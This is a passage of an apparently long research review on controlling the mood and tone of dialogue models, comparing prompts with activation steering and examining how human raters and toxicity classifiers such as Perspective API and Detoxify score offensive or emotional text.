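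Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.78 for valence but only 0.17 for arousal. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was more even, at 0.68 and 0.58. Several models scored close to zero for arousal. Adding example lines raised Mistral's scores to 0.84 and 0.37. So intensity words produced graded changes in the better models, mainly in how pleasant the replies sounded. The replies also tended to be more positive and less aroused than requested, which is the wrong direction on both scales for an impatient robot. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

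In *VA-DPO*, Kim (2026) used numbers from −1 to +1 instead of words. On 1,000 test items, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) reached correlations of 0.80 for valence and 0.46 for arousal when the system prompt included the two target numbers. Adding four examples raised these to 0.85 and 0.59.

Kim then trained the model to match the target more closely. The model wrote several replies to each request, and a scoring model estimated the valence and arousal of each one. When one reply was clearly closer to the target than another, training made the closer one more probable and the other less probable. The correlations rose to 0.93 and 0.75, and the average distance from the target fell from 0.138 with the system prompt to 0.092.

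The same scoring model supplied both the training signal and the results, so the dialogue model could have learned the scorer's quirks. The improvement was similar, from 0.163 to 0.097, when measured with a second scoring model that was not used in training. However, an AI judge's ratings of the replies fell from 3.68 to 3.11 for relevance and from 3.52 to 3.16 for naturalness on a five-point scale.

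Arousal was harder to control than valence in both studies. Measurement may partly explain this, since Kim's scoring model was much less accurate on arousal. Written instructions may also be part of the problem, since *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports shifting each scale separately by changing a model's internal activity.

The correlations are a poor measure of calibration. The average distance is a better one, but Kim doesn't report it for a model that always writes neutral text. If most of the targets were mild, that model might also have come quite close to them.

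### Twenty rounds and a hundred turns

All the results so far come from single replies or short exchanges. Fazzi and colleagues also let two copies of a model chat for 20 rounds, one with a very pleasant mood and the other with a very unpleasant one, both highly excited. Averaged over ten conversations per model, the gap in valence on the five-level scale changed as follows:

| Model | First exchange | Last exchange |
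|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 1.4 |

In one chat, the miserable character Alex opened by predicting a disaster and was soon telling the cheerful one, "You're impossible, Marie. I love that about you." The researchers had written an opening greeting for each mood, so the models may not have produced all of the initial gap in mood. The characters' moods may then have converged because the models lost track of the instruction, or because they responded to each other, as a grumpy person might warm to a cheerful friend.

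Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, removed the partner's influence by writing the user's side in advance, as 100 scripts of 100 turns each about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. Three models each answered every script once with no style instruction, once with instructions to be sarcastic, and once with instructions to be cold and impersonal, which produced 90,000 replies. An AI judge, guided by examples that five people had rated, scored each reply on seven-point scales.

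Early in the conversations, the instructions worked well. Over the first 33 turns, sarcasm raised the score for provoking negative emotion by 3.0 to 4.1 points, and coldness lowered the score for empathic language by 2.6 to 3.2. The researchers then measured how far each styled reply was from the default reply to the same message, averaging over the scales relevant to that style:

| Model | Sarcastic: early | Sarcastic: late | Cold: early | Cold: late |
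|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini lost about 60% of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of its own. All three became somewhat warmer under the cold instruction. Reani and colleagues worry most about this warming, which they call "lock-in". But the models kept between 72% and 85% of the original distance, so a user who asked for a cold assistant would still mostly have had one.

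The late figures may slightly overstate how much of the effect remained. The measure ignores the direction of a difference, so even two batches of default replies would be some distance apart. The scripted users also never react, whereas a real person would probably have complained about the sarcasm long before the hundredth reply, which might have changed the model's tone sooner.

The fading may occur because the instruction makes up a shrinking share of the text the model is processing. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models had clearly drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, with this dilution as a suspected cause. Length alone can't explain the fading, because Gemini's sarcasm lasted through the same 100 turns. The fading also varied by topic. Over a full conversation, the sarcastic replies moved 0.67 points closer to the default in entertainment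 and 1.55 points closer in the other three subjects. Training that discourages mockery of people with medical or money problems would produce that pattern.

The position of an instruction also affects how often models follow it. In *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations*, Madani, Saha and Srihari (2024) asked models to use a named support strategy, such as offering a different perspective, in their next reply. When the prompt had the usual layout, with the strategy first and the whole conversation after it, Llama 2 followed the strategy 14% of the time and Llama 3 59% of the time. The researchers then moved all but the latest message into the system prompt, either before or after the strategy. The better arrangement raised the rates to 77% for Llama 2 and 82% for Llama 3. Fine-tuning on examples raised both above 93%, even with the usual layout.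 The study tested strategies rather than affects, but the same change of layout would be easy to try when a model gradually stops expressing the mood it was given.

Nyberg and colleagues' robot avoids part of this problem because every request to its models included the designated affect. The robot was meant to change mood during the game, so a new "impatient" label might follow several minutes of cheerful conversation. None of these experiments changed the label partway through a conversation, and no published test seems to have done so with the leading models of late 2026.

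## Experiments that change the model's internal activity

When a robot labeled "impatient" keeps sounding cheerful, either the model can't write impatient lines or it can but the label doesn't prompt it to. A label-swap test can't distinguish between these explanations. Activation steering can help because it changes the numbers the network computes while writing, but leaves the input the same. If steering makes the robot sound impatient in the same situations, the model can express the mood and the problem is that the label doesn't elicit it.

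A failure is harder to interpret. The researcher may have found the wrong direction inside the model, or pushed too weakly or too hard.

### From labelled text to a style vector

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They sorted about 54,000 emotion-labeled Reddit comments into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. Then they ran the comments through the model and recorded its activations at every layer, or stage of processing.

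For a target emotion $t$ and a layer $i$, the style vector is the average activation on comments with that emotion, minus the average on the others:

$$v^{(i)}(t) = \bar a^{(i)}(t) - \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} \bar a^{(i)}(c_j)$$

Here $c_1, \dots, c_s$ are the other categories, which all count equally however many comments they contain. While the model writes, the software adds the vector at every layer and for every token, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$:

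$$\hat a^{(i)} = a^{(i)} + \lambda\, v^{(i)}(t)$$

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for angry comments and (1, 2) for the rest. The style vector is then (2, −1). At a strength of 0.15, an activation of (1.5, 1.8) becomes (1.8, 1.65), and the next layer uses the altered numbers. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

This procedure does not require the model to understand the word "angry" in an instruction. A developer could apply it to the map-game robot using the crowd workers' lines, preferably sorted by the affect that raters found in them.

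### What 190 readers noticed

Diallo and colleagues gave the model 19 writing tasks, such as describing a piece of art or writing a letter to one's parents. For each task, the model produced a text for every combination of six emotions and eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. A different group of ten people read the texts for each task, and the 190 participants gave over 7,000 ratings. They rated each text from 0 to 7 on all six emotions and on comprehensibility.

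This table gives the average rating for the target emotion, followed by comprehensibility:

| Strength | Disgust | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 / 5.83 | 0.85 / 5.79 | 0.91 / 5.91 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 / 5.70 | 2.17 / 5.69 | 1.63 / 5.66 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 / 4.66 | 4.03 / 5.22 | 2.95 / 5.16 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 / 2.77 | 4.80 / 4.11 | 3.10 / 4.10 |

Sadness rose from 1.35 to 3.54. Joy started at 2.57, because readers already found the ordinary texts fairly cheerful, and peaked at 4.63 before falling back to 3.83 at the highest strength. Surprise fell from 1.47 to 1.18, so steering towards it failed. A shortage of examples can't explain this failure, since the surprise vector came from 5,839 comments and the successful fear vector from only 814.

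The researchers recommend a strength of about 0.15, where the texts stay clear. But disgust at that strength is still rated below 2 out of 7, and many readers probably wouldn't call such a text disgusted. Fear at 0.25 seems a better tradeoff, with a rating of 4.03 and a fairly small loss of clarity. For disgust, the last two steps, from 0.25 to 0.35, raised the emotion rating by only 0.32 points and lowered comprehensibility by 1.89 points.

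The effect sizes in the study are easy to misread. Partial eta squared, $\eta_p^2$, compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that the analysis leaves unexplained:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

where each $SS$ is a sum of squared differences. For ratings of disgust, the value is 0.616 for target emotion and 0.291 for steering strength. The larger figure reflects how much disgust readers found in texts steered towards disgust compared with joy, fear and so on, with all strengths pooled. The smaller one reflects how disgust changed with strength, pooled over all six targets, including joy, which reduces it. A third figure, 0.238, measures how far the effect of strength depended on the target, and comes closest to what an operator wants to know. The abstract gives the 0.616 in a sentence about moderate steering strengths,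 which could suggest that it measures the effect of turning up the strength.

The analysis also treats the 190 participants as independent, although each condition contained only 19 different texts. The averages might differ noticeably with other writing tasks, but the increases for disgust and fear are so large that this is unlikely to overturn them. The increases are also fairly specific to the emotion being steered. At full strength, disgust steering produced a disgust rating of 4.86, while fear steering produced a disgust rating of only 1.18.

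### A change of tone or a change of story

In Diallo and colleagues' examples, changing the style also changes the content, which doesn't fit well with their comparison of style to a filter that leaves the facts unchanged. When asked for a typical day in the life of a 1980s family, the ordinary model wrote about spaghetti, board games and *The Cosby Show*. With anger at 0.2, the mother has to do the laundry by hand because she can't afford a washing machine, and the father spends the evening drinking beer. The narrator is hardly angrier, but the model has invented circumstances that a reader might be angry about.

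Inventing events to convey an emotion may be fine in fiction, but a robot in a timed game shouldn't invent a delay to sound impatient. The ratings don't distinguish invented events from angry wording, because a reader can find anger in either.

### People and the classifier

The researchers also scored the emotion in each text with an automatic classifier, which had an accuracy of 66% on a balanced test. For each emotion, they correlated its average score with the average human rating across the eight strengths. The result was 0.985 for disgust, 0.973 for fear, 0.971 for sadness, 0.813 for joy, 0.758 for anger and 0.157 for surprise, with a mean of 0.776. (The abstract presents that mean as agreement about quality, but it comes from the ratings of emotional intensity.)

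These correlations are between eight pairs of averages, so they give little evidence of whether the classifier would judge a single reply as a person would. Individual readers didn't agree closely with each other. The reliability of one person's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43 for every emotion except surprise, where it was 0.05. Averaging ten people's ratings raised it to between 0.71 and 0.87, and to 0.28 for surprise.

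The anger results show that a respectable correlation can hide a serious error. The classifier mostly classified steered anger as disgust. As the strength rose, its anger score increased only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score for the same texts increased from 0.2 to above 0.5. People also noticed some disgust, but at full strength they rated anger higher, at 3.10 compared with 2.68 for disgust. A developer who relied on the classifier would have mistaken the anger vector for a disgust vector.

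### Emotion circuits

A style vector changes a whole layer, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the individual parts of the model that matter for expressing emotion. They wrote 480 short descriptions of everyday events with good, neutral or bad outcomes, and told the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to reply to each one in six emotions. For each event, they subtracted the average activation over the six replies from each reply's activation, which left the differences between emotions.

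The researchers then ranked neurons (single units within a layer) and attention heads (which bring in information from earlier tokens) by how strongly each pushed the activations towards an emotion. About 560 of the top-ranked components make up what they call an emotion circuit. To use the circuit, they added the recorded difference for the target emotion to those components only, without any emotion in the prompt.

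On a fresh set of 480 events, another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each reply's style matched the target. On Llama, the instruction succeeded 99.0% of the time, ordinary steering 91.2% and the circuit 99.7%. The circuit's lead over the instruction amounts to about 20 replies out of 2,880. The researchers repeated the test on Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, and doubled the strength for the circuit:

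| Emotion requested from Qwen | Instruction | Steering | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 90.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Surprise | 94.2% | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| Disgust | 88.3% | 3.7% | 100% |
| Sadness | 87.3% | 4.9% | 56.7% |
| Fear | 93.5% | 0% | 40.6% |
| Anger | 95.8% | 0.6% | 18.3% |

With Qwen, the instruction was clearly the best method overall. Changing the model's internal activity worked less well, possibly because of how the researchers did it. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions, but that is hard to reconcile with Qwen replying angrily when told to. The steering settings may have suited Llama better.

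Success also depended heavily on the situation. Qwen's sadness circuit succeeded 96% of the time after bad outcomes and 32% after good ones, while its happiness circuit succeeded 60% of the time after bad outcomes and 100% after good ones. A robot may therefore need a much stronger intervention to sound excited after a lost round than after a win.

Some of the study's other evidence concerns only the model's internal activations. To test whether the components are necessary, the researchers switched them off and measured how far the activations still pointed in the emotion's direction. Switching off two to four neurons per layer cut this score sharply, but the researchers don't report whether the replies became less emotional. Even the internal result is doubtful for attention heads in Qwen. Switching off one top-ranked head per layer lowered the score by 62 to 153 points, depending on the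 emotion, but switching off one at random also lowered it by 129.

The study is also limited in what it can show about labels, because they found their directions using activations from replies in which the instruction had already worked. The method can explain how a successful instruction acts, but it wasn't designed to find moods that a model can express but a label fails to evoke. Diallo and colleagues' vectors, which came from Reddit comments, are better suited to finding such moods, although their study has no condition with a written instruction for comparison.

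### Stronger feeling in situations that already call for it

Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, also built their vectors from prompted replies. Their method, EmoVec, compares a neutral and an emotional reply to the same scenario and adds the resulting vector at the model's last layer. They tested eight emotions on three models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the average emotional intensity score GPT-4o gave the replies rose from 69.5 out of 100 without steering to 84.2 at the highest steering strength.

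The starting score is high because the scenarios invite the emotion. In one test of anger, a partner has spent much of the couple's emergency fund without asking, and the question is how "you" feel inside. So the study measures whether steering can intensify a fitting emotion, which is easier than replacing it with another. Still, the results weaken the idea that steering toward negative emotions always fails on Qwen, since anger rose from 65.1 to 83.4 and fear from 77.8 to 86.4 on the same model where Wang and colleagues' vectors had failed.

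The replies also drifted from their original meaning. On a measure where 1 means identical, similarity to the unsteered reply fell to 0.92 at the lowest strength and 0.80 at the highest. Some drift is unavoidable, because an angrier reply must use different words, but the measure can't distinguish this change in wording from a change in what the reply claims.

People had a smaller role in this study than in Diallo and colleagues'. Two annotators scored ten replies per emotion, and their averaged scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.752, ranging from 0.574 for sadness to 0.890 for surprise. This supports using GPT-4o as a scorer, but testing whether readers find steered replies more emotional than unsteered ones would require comparing human ratings at each steering strength. Yong and colleagues also didn't compare steering with simply asking the model for more emotion, though they had used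 such a request to create the vectors.

To remove the influence of particular scenarios, the published formulas subtract each emotion's average difference between emotional and neutral replies. That average is close to what other researchers use as the steering vector. Subtracting it leaves variation between scenarios, and it isn't clear why the main direction of that variation should represent the emotion. The code may do something different from the formulas.

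### Nine small models

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, reports that steering worked in all nine models tested, which had between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. To test this, Jeong added an emotion's direction to the model's internal activations and checked whether they then pointed further in that direction. Adding the direction makes some increase almost inevitable.

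The size of the increase isn't informative either. For happiness, it was 16 in one version of Llama 3.2 and 7,591 in one version of Gemma 3. Jeong attributes much of the variation to the geometry of the models' activations. Gemma 3's activations nearly all point in the same direction whatever the text is about, so a small change to them produces a huge change in the score.

Jeong scored the text itself with an emotion classifier, and the scores shifted in the expected direction in 37 of 40 cases. The same classifier mistook anger for disgust in Diallo and colleagues' study, and no human raters checked Jeong's result. The shift could also be abrupt. When Jeong steered an aggressive text by GPT-2 towards calm, the classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041 as the steering strength rose from 0.01 to 0.02. A robot whose mood should change gradually would need a strength between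 those two that produces a moderate level of anger, if one exists.

Stronger steering ruined the text in several models. Gemma 3 repeated itself ("contentment contentment"), Llama 3.2 became incoherent and Qwen2.5 switched to Chinese. Jeong tracked this with perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model and equals 2 to the power of the average loss in bits per token. For the basic version of Llama 3.2, perplexity rose from 15 at the weakest setting to 1,870 at the strongest. But low perplexity doesn't guarantee readable text. For the instruction-trained Gemma 3, it fell from 60.5 to 19.6 because repetition is predictable.

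### Formal, informal and funny

The broadest comparison with prompting comes from October 2026. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, tested nine models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on 23 attributes. The prompts were short, such as a request to respond "informally, in a relaxed, conversational way". The researchers compared them with two kinds of steering. Constant steering adds a direction $d$ at one fixed strength. Adaptive steering calculates the strength from the current activation $h$:

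$$\alpha = w \cdot h + b$$

Training on 60 example replies sets $w$ and $b$ for each layer, while the direction and the rest of the model stay fixed. The trained formula can, for example, push less when the text is already formal.

For the styles below, a judge model scored each reply on style and on whether it answered the question. The table shows the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low. For toxicity, the table shows only a safety classifier's score.

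| Requested | Prompt | Constant steering | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 99.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Informal | 41.5 | 48.1 | 15.4 |
| Serious | 98.2 | 96.5 | 97.6 |
| Humorous | 83.9 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Non-toxic | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| Toxic | 15.4 | 20.6 | 61.0 |

The models would probably have written formal, serious and non-toxic replies anyway, so the apparently near-perfect control that every method achieves over these styles is weak evidence that the methods work. The comparison by attribute doesn't include results for the models without a prompt or steering, which would be needed to check this. The opposite styles are a better test, and the methods differ widely on them.

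Prompting did best for humour. No method did well for informality, and adaptive steering did by far the worst. On the larger Gemma 2 model, adaptive steering scored 1.1 for informality, compared with 73.7 for prompting and 76.8 for constant steering. Learning the steering strength from examples therefore doesn't always work better than using a constant strength.

Toxicity is the clearest case of a weak instruction. The prompt scored 0 on seven of the nine models, while adaptive steering scored between 41 and 72 on those seven. The models could evidently write toxic text, but the prompt didn't get them to do it. Constant steering scored less than 10 on five of the seven, so a developer who had tried only that method might have wrongly concluded that those five couldn't write toxic text. None of the 23 attributes was an emotion, so the study doesn't show where impatience would fall.

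Gurgurov and colleagues also combined each behaviour with a requested language. Prompting averaged 72.4 on these pairs. Constant steering fell to 49.6, because two vectors that work separately can interfere when added together. Training the two adaptive strengths together raised the average to 82.5. A robot that should be impatient without being offensive needs two properties at once, so using a separate vector for each could easily work poorly.

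### The cost to ordinary replies

Constant steering also lowered accuracy in tests of knowledge and reasoning. For two Llama models, average accuracy fell from 70.7% without steering to 62.3% with constant steering for one attribute and 41.6% for two. Adaptive steering lowered it less, to 68.1% for one attribute and 63.9% for two.

In *Right Token, Right Time* (November 2026), Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues measured how much steering reduces writing quality. They steered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 away from toxicity while it answered ordinary requests, where there was presumably little toxicity to remove. Two judge models compared each answer with the unsteered one, so a win rate of 50% means no preference. Diversity is the share of two-word sequences that aren't repeats.

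| Method | Perplexity | Diversity | Win rates from the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | 0.91 | |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 23.5 | 0.90 | 42.4% and 46.3% |
| Steering every token | 41.2 | 0.68 | 43.2% and 44.9% |
| Steering half the tokens, chosen at random | 30.2 | 0.81 | 50.1% and 52.3% |
| Steering half the tokens, chosen by need | 23.9 | 0.90 | 56.2% and 55.6% |

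Steering every token made the writing less predictable and much more repetitive. The safety instruction kept the writing fluent, but the judges preferred the ordinary answers, perhaps because the instruction made the model too cautious.

The last row uses a rule that Eshraghi and colleagues designed. Before each token, the software checks how far the activations already point in the desired direction and keeps a running average of recent shortfalls. The larger this average, the more likely the software is to steer that token. It therefore leaves most of an already polite answer alone. It isn't obvious why this would make answers better than the unsteered ones, so I would put more weight on the lack of damage than on the win rates above 50%.

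The researchers also steered neutral text towards fear and sadness. Steering about half of the tokens by the same rule produced 89% to 92% of the shift from steering all of them, and a larger shift than a carefully revised prompt did. They measured these shifts with a classifier. Diallo and colleagues found that a classifier's averages closely followed human ratings, at least for fear and sadness.

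### Choosing between a prompt and a push

A prompt is the sensible first thing to try for most moods. It needs only an ordinary input box, matched or nearly matched the best internal method on Llama, and was far more reliable on Qwen. Steering requires access to the model's activations, and a steering strength that suits one model can be useless or destructive in another. The strengths in these studies also can't be compared directly, because the researchers added vectors of different lengths at different layers.

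Steering is worth trying when a model doesn't follow the instruction, or when a developer has many examples of a tone but can't describe it well. The robot's mixture of impatience and teasing might be such a tone. An operator can also increase the steering strength in small steps, although equal steps don't produce equal changes in the mood readers perceive.

For the map-game robot, the tester would learn most by comparing the two methods. The tester could run the same model in the same situations with the "impatient" label, with an impatience vector at several strengths, and with a random vector of the same length, to check whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. Human raters would score each line for mood, offensiveness and clarity. If the vector produced clear, impatient lines where the label produced cheerful ones, more training on the label would be worth trying. If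 neither method produced clear, impatient lines, the developer would first need better examples of impatience.

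## What raters and automatic scorers measure

If a model followed its offensiveness score perfectly, a line requested at 2 would get an average rating of 2 from raters like those who scored the training data, or a 2 from the classifier used in their place. A player might still be offended, because the player may judge the line differently from the raters, whose average score doesn't show how much they disagreed with each other.

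### Five ratings and one mean

Here are invented offensiveness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for two lines after a lost round:

| Line | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You could have found that one sooner." | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| "My grandmother would have found it by now, and she's dead." | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 | 2.2 | 1.79 |

An average rating doesn't show whether the raters agreed. Suppose four people rate two lines of dialogue for offensiveness. All four find the first line mildly rude, while three don't mind the second at all and one finds it extremely offensive. If both lines average 2.2, they enter the training data with the same score, and the model learns to treat both as examples of what to produce when asked for a 2.

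The standard error is 0.2 for the first line's mean and 0.8 for the second's. With five ratings, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of the mean. The first line's interval runs from 1.6 to 2.8, and the second's from the bottom of the scale to 4.4. Estimating the second mean as precisely as the first would take about 80 raters, and the joke would still badly offend some players. A developer who wants to avoid such lines could train on the share of raters who gave a 4 or 5, which is zero for the first line and 20% for the second.

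Noise in the means also distorts the scale. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between texts. If one rater's reliability is $R_1$, the reliability of a mean of $k$ ratings is

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

Diallo and colleagues measured a single reader's reliability at 0.24 for sadness and 0.43 for disgust. Averaging five such readers would raise these to 0.61 and 0.79. A line with an extreme mean score is usually extreme partly by chance, so its long-run average lies closer to the overall mean $m$. For a line with score $s$ and reliability $R_k$, the best simple estimate of that average is $m + R_k(s - m)$. If $m$ is 2.5 and the reliability is 0.6, lines scored 1 have a long-run average of about 1.6, and lines scored 5 have one of about 4. A model that learned these scores perfectly would therefore still generate lines less extreme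 than their target scores at both ends of the scale.

### Who finds what offensive

Raters often disagree about what is offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of posts that raters sorted into hate speech, offensive and normal. Raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 67.9% of the posts whose final label was "offensive", 50.5% of those labelled hate speech and 35.5% of those labelled normal. The paper attributes this to people drawing the line between hateful and merely offensive at different points. Part of the pattern may also arise because "offensive" is the middle category, so raters can depart from it in two directions. A robot's teasing falls in the middle of the scale, where the labels are least reliable.

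Most projects use three to five raters per conversation, too few to show how opinion divides. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, about 60% of the judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The crowd's majority differed from a safety expert's verdict on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert saw a problem in 30% of the conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%. Crowds aren't always more lenient than experts. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites earlier research in which amateurs marked more text as hate speech than experts did.

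The rule for combining raters' votes can affect a label as much as the choice of raters. Suppose 40% of people find a reply offensive. If five random people vote and the majority decides, the reply is labeled "offensive" 32% of the time. Baheti and colleagues required only two votes out of five, which raises that to 66%. Their raters also agreed less about chatbots' replies than about people's, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32 versus 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers blame incoherent replies, such as the quarter of DialoGPT's that weren't plausible answers. Raters are therefore less consistent when judging the kind of text used to test dialogue models.

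Raters disagree partly because of what they believe. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. When posts were prejudiced against Black people, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find them less offensive (r = −0.51), and raters who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to find them more offensive (r = 0.45). The first correlation accounts for about a quarter of the variation between raters. The raters' own race mattered less. Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59.

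Conservative raters were less offended than liberal ones by the racist posts, but more offended by harmless posts with swearing, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. Researchers sometimes correct for harsh and lenient raters by shifting all of a person's scores up or down. That correction can't work here, because the same person is lenient about one kind of post and harsh about another.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compares members of a targeted group with outsiders and finds significant differences in both directions. Outsiders missed harm that members saw, and also saw harm where members saw none. *IYKYK* warns that even this comparison treats each group's members as if they all thought alike. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) more cautiously instructs a language model to estimate what share of a broad pool of people would find a post offensive,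 then predict whether a particular group would find it more or less so, with "no difference" as an acceptable answer. This share could also serve as a control signal, and would be easier to interpret than a mean.

Expert raters also disagree with one another. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports a single-rater reliability of only 0.27 for experts judging a mental-health chatbot's replies. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes replies, and their disagreement was consistent because they followed different clinical principles. When two experts apply opposed standards, the average of their ratings may correspond to a reply that neither would approve.

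More raters help make results repeatable. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculates how many raters per item a reliable comparison needs. For one measure of error, accounting for raters' habits across items raised the best number from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 on DICES. The robot study used five raters per line, well below the higher figure for either dataset.

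### Choosing the worst of four

Rating scales introduce errors of their own. Some raters avoid the ends of the scale, and a rater who has just read several vicious comments may find a moderately rude one harmless. In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) instead showed raters four Reddit comments at a time and asked which was the most offensive and which the least. Each answer orders five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two.

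Each of the 6,000 comments appeared in eight sets of four, and six people judged each set, giving 48 judgements per comment. A comment's score is the share of times raters chose it as most offensive minus the share of times they chose it as least offensive. A comment chosen as most offensive 20 times and least offensive 4 times scores (20 − 4) / 48 ≈ 0.33. The researchers repeatedly split the judgements into two halves and scored the comments from each half. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, so a new group of similar raters would probably rank the comments in much the same way.

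The method suits a control signal that needs many fine levels, but it still hides disagreement among raters. A comment that half the raters call the most offensive and half call the least offensive scores 0, as does a comment that nobody picks as either. The scores are also relative. Raters must pick a most offensive line even from a set of four polite ones, so a developer would need some direct ratings to decide at what score a player would find a line rude.

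### Robots, neutral lines and careless raters

Typicality ratings depend on who the rater thinks is speaking. The raters in Nyberg and colleagues' study knew that the lines came from a robot, which may have made them lenient about odd wording. That leniency would narrow the gap in scores between good and bad lines, which may partly explain why four of the models matched human writers. The typicality scores from this study measure how ordinary a line is for a robot. The researchers suggest asking people to judge a line as if a person had written it, or to say whether it makes sense.

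Affect is hardest to measure near the middle of the scale. The robot study's summary counts a line as excited even if its average rating is as low as 0.2, which is the average of one vote for "slightly excited" and four for "indifferent". Almost any stray vote therefore moves a line out of the neutral category, which probably helps explain why neutral lines were so rare in the data. The multi-task model trained only on game lines didn't identify any neutral lines correctly (an F1 score of 0.00). Counting votes before averaging would keep the line in the example neutral and give a robot that should sound indifferent more lines to learn from.

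Careless answers are hard to spot when no answer is wrong. Someone who picks numbers from 1 to 5 at random averages 3, so one such person among five raters pulls a line at 1.5 up to 1.8 and a line at 4.5 down to 4.2. Nyberg and colleagues looked through the results by hand and removed people who kept giving the same answer, but admit that this misses anyone who varies their random answers. Other studies used different checks:

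- Aroyo and colleagues recorded how long people took, and looked for raters who often needed less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds.
- Hada and colleagues answered about 5% of the questions themselves and dropped workers who matched fewer than 70% of those answers.
- Diallo and colleagues first gave people five descriptions of emotional events, and accepted only those who identified the main emotion in at least three.

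The last two checks can also exclude attentive people with unusual opinions. A factual question, such as which country the player missed, tests attention regardless of taste. It won't detect someone who reads carefully and then rates at random.

### What a toxicity score means

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has been the standard toxicity classifier since 2017. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study it and conclude that it was never suited to such a central role.

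Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The labelling instructions counted a comment as toxic if it met either part of this definition, so the classifier learned a broader category than the definition describes. The classifier also scores text without context. "I hope this game will be your last" contains no rude word, and a reader would need to know the situation to tell whether it is a threat or a clumsy farewell. In one test on tweets by members of the US Congress, the classifier's F1 score for political incivility, as judged by human coders, did not exceed 0.33 at any cut-off.

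Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half not. If 90% of the texts that scored 0.9 on that set were toxic, a 0.9 there meant odds of 9 to 1. The odds would be lower for a mostly polite robot. If only 5% of its lines are toxic, they become 9 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.47, a probability of 32%. A score of 0.9 also doesn't mean that nine in ten readers would object, or that the text is nine-tenths as rude as possible.

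Detoxify, the classifier that provided Korbak and colleagues' "good" and "bad" markers, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions. Jigsaw's *Research* page describes one of them, a public competition based on about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform. Detoxify's makers warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent.

### The same text with a new score

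Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how this changed the scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether models continue them offensively. In the scores published in 2020, 21,744 openings were rated toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same openings in February 2023, only 11,676 were rated toxic.

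They also rescored old output from 37 models in HELM, a public comparison of language models. Toxicity scores changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd on the same output. Rescoring also lowered the worst-case score of UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, from 33.2% to 23.6% just months after publication. Its developers had compared it with older methods using those methods' scores from an earlier paper. Rescoring all the methods together made UDDIA look worse relative to the older ones.

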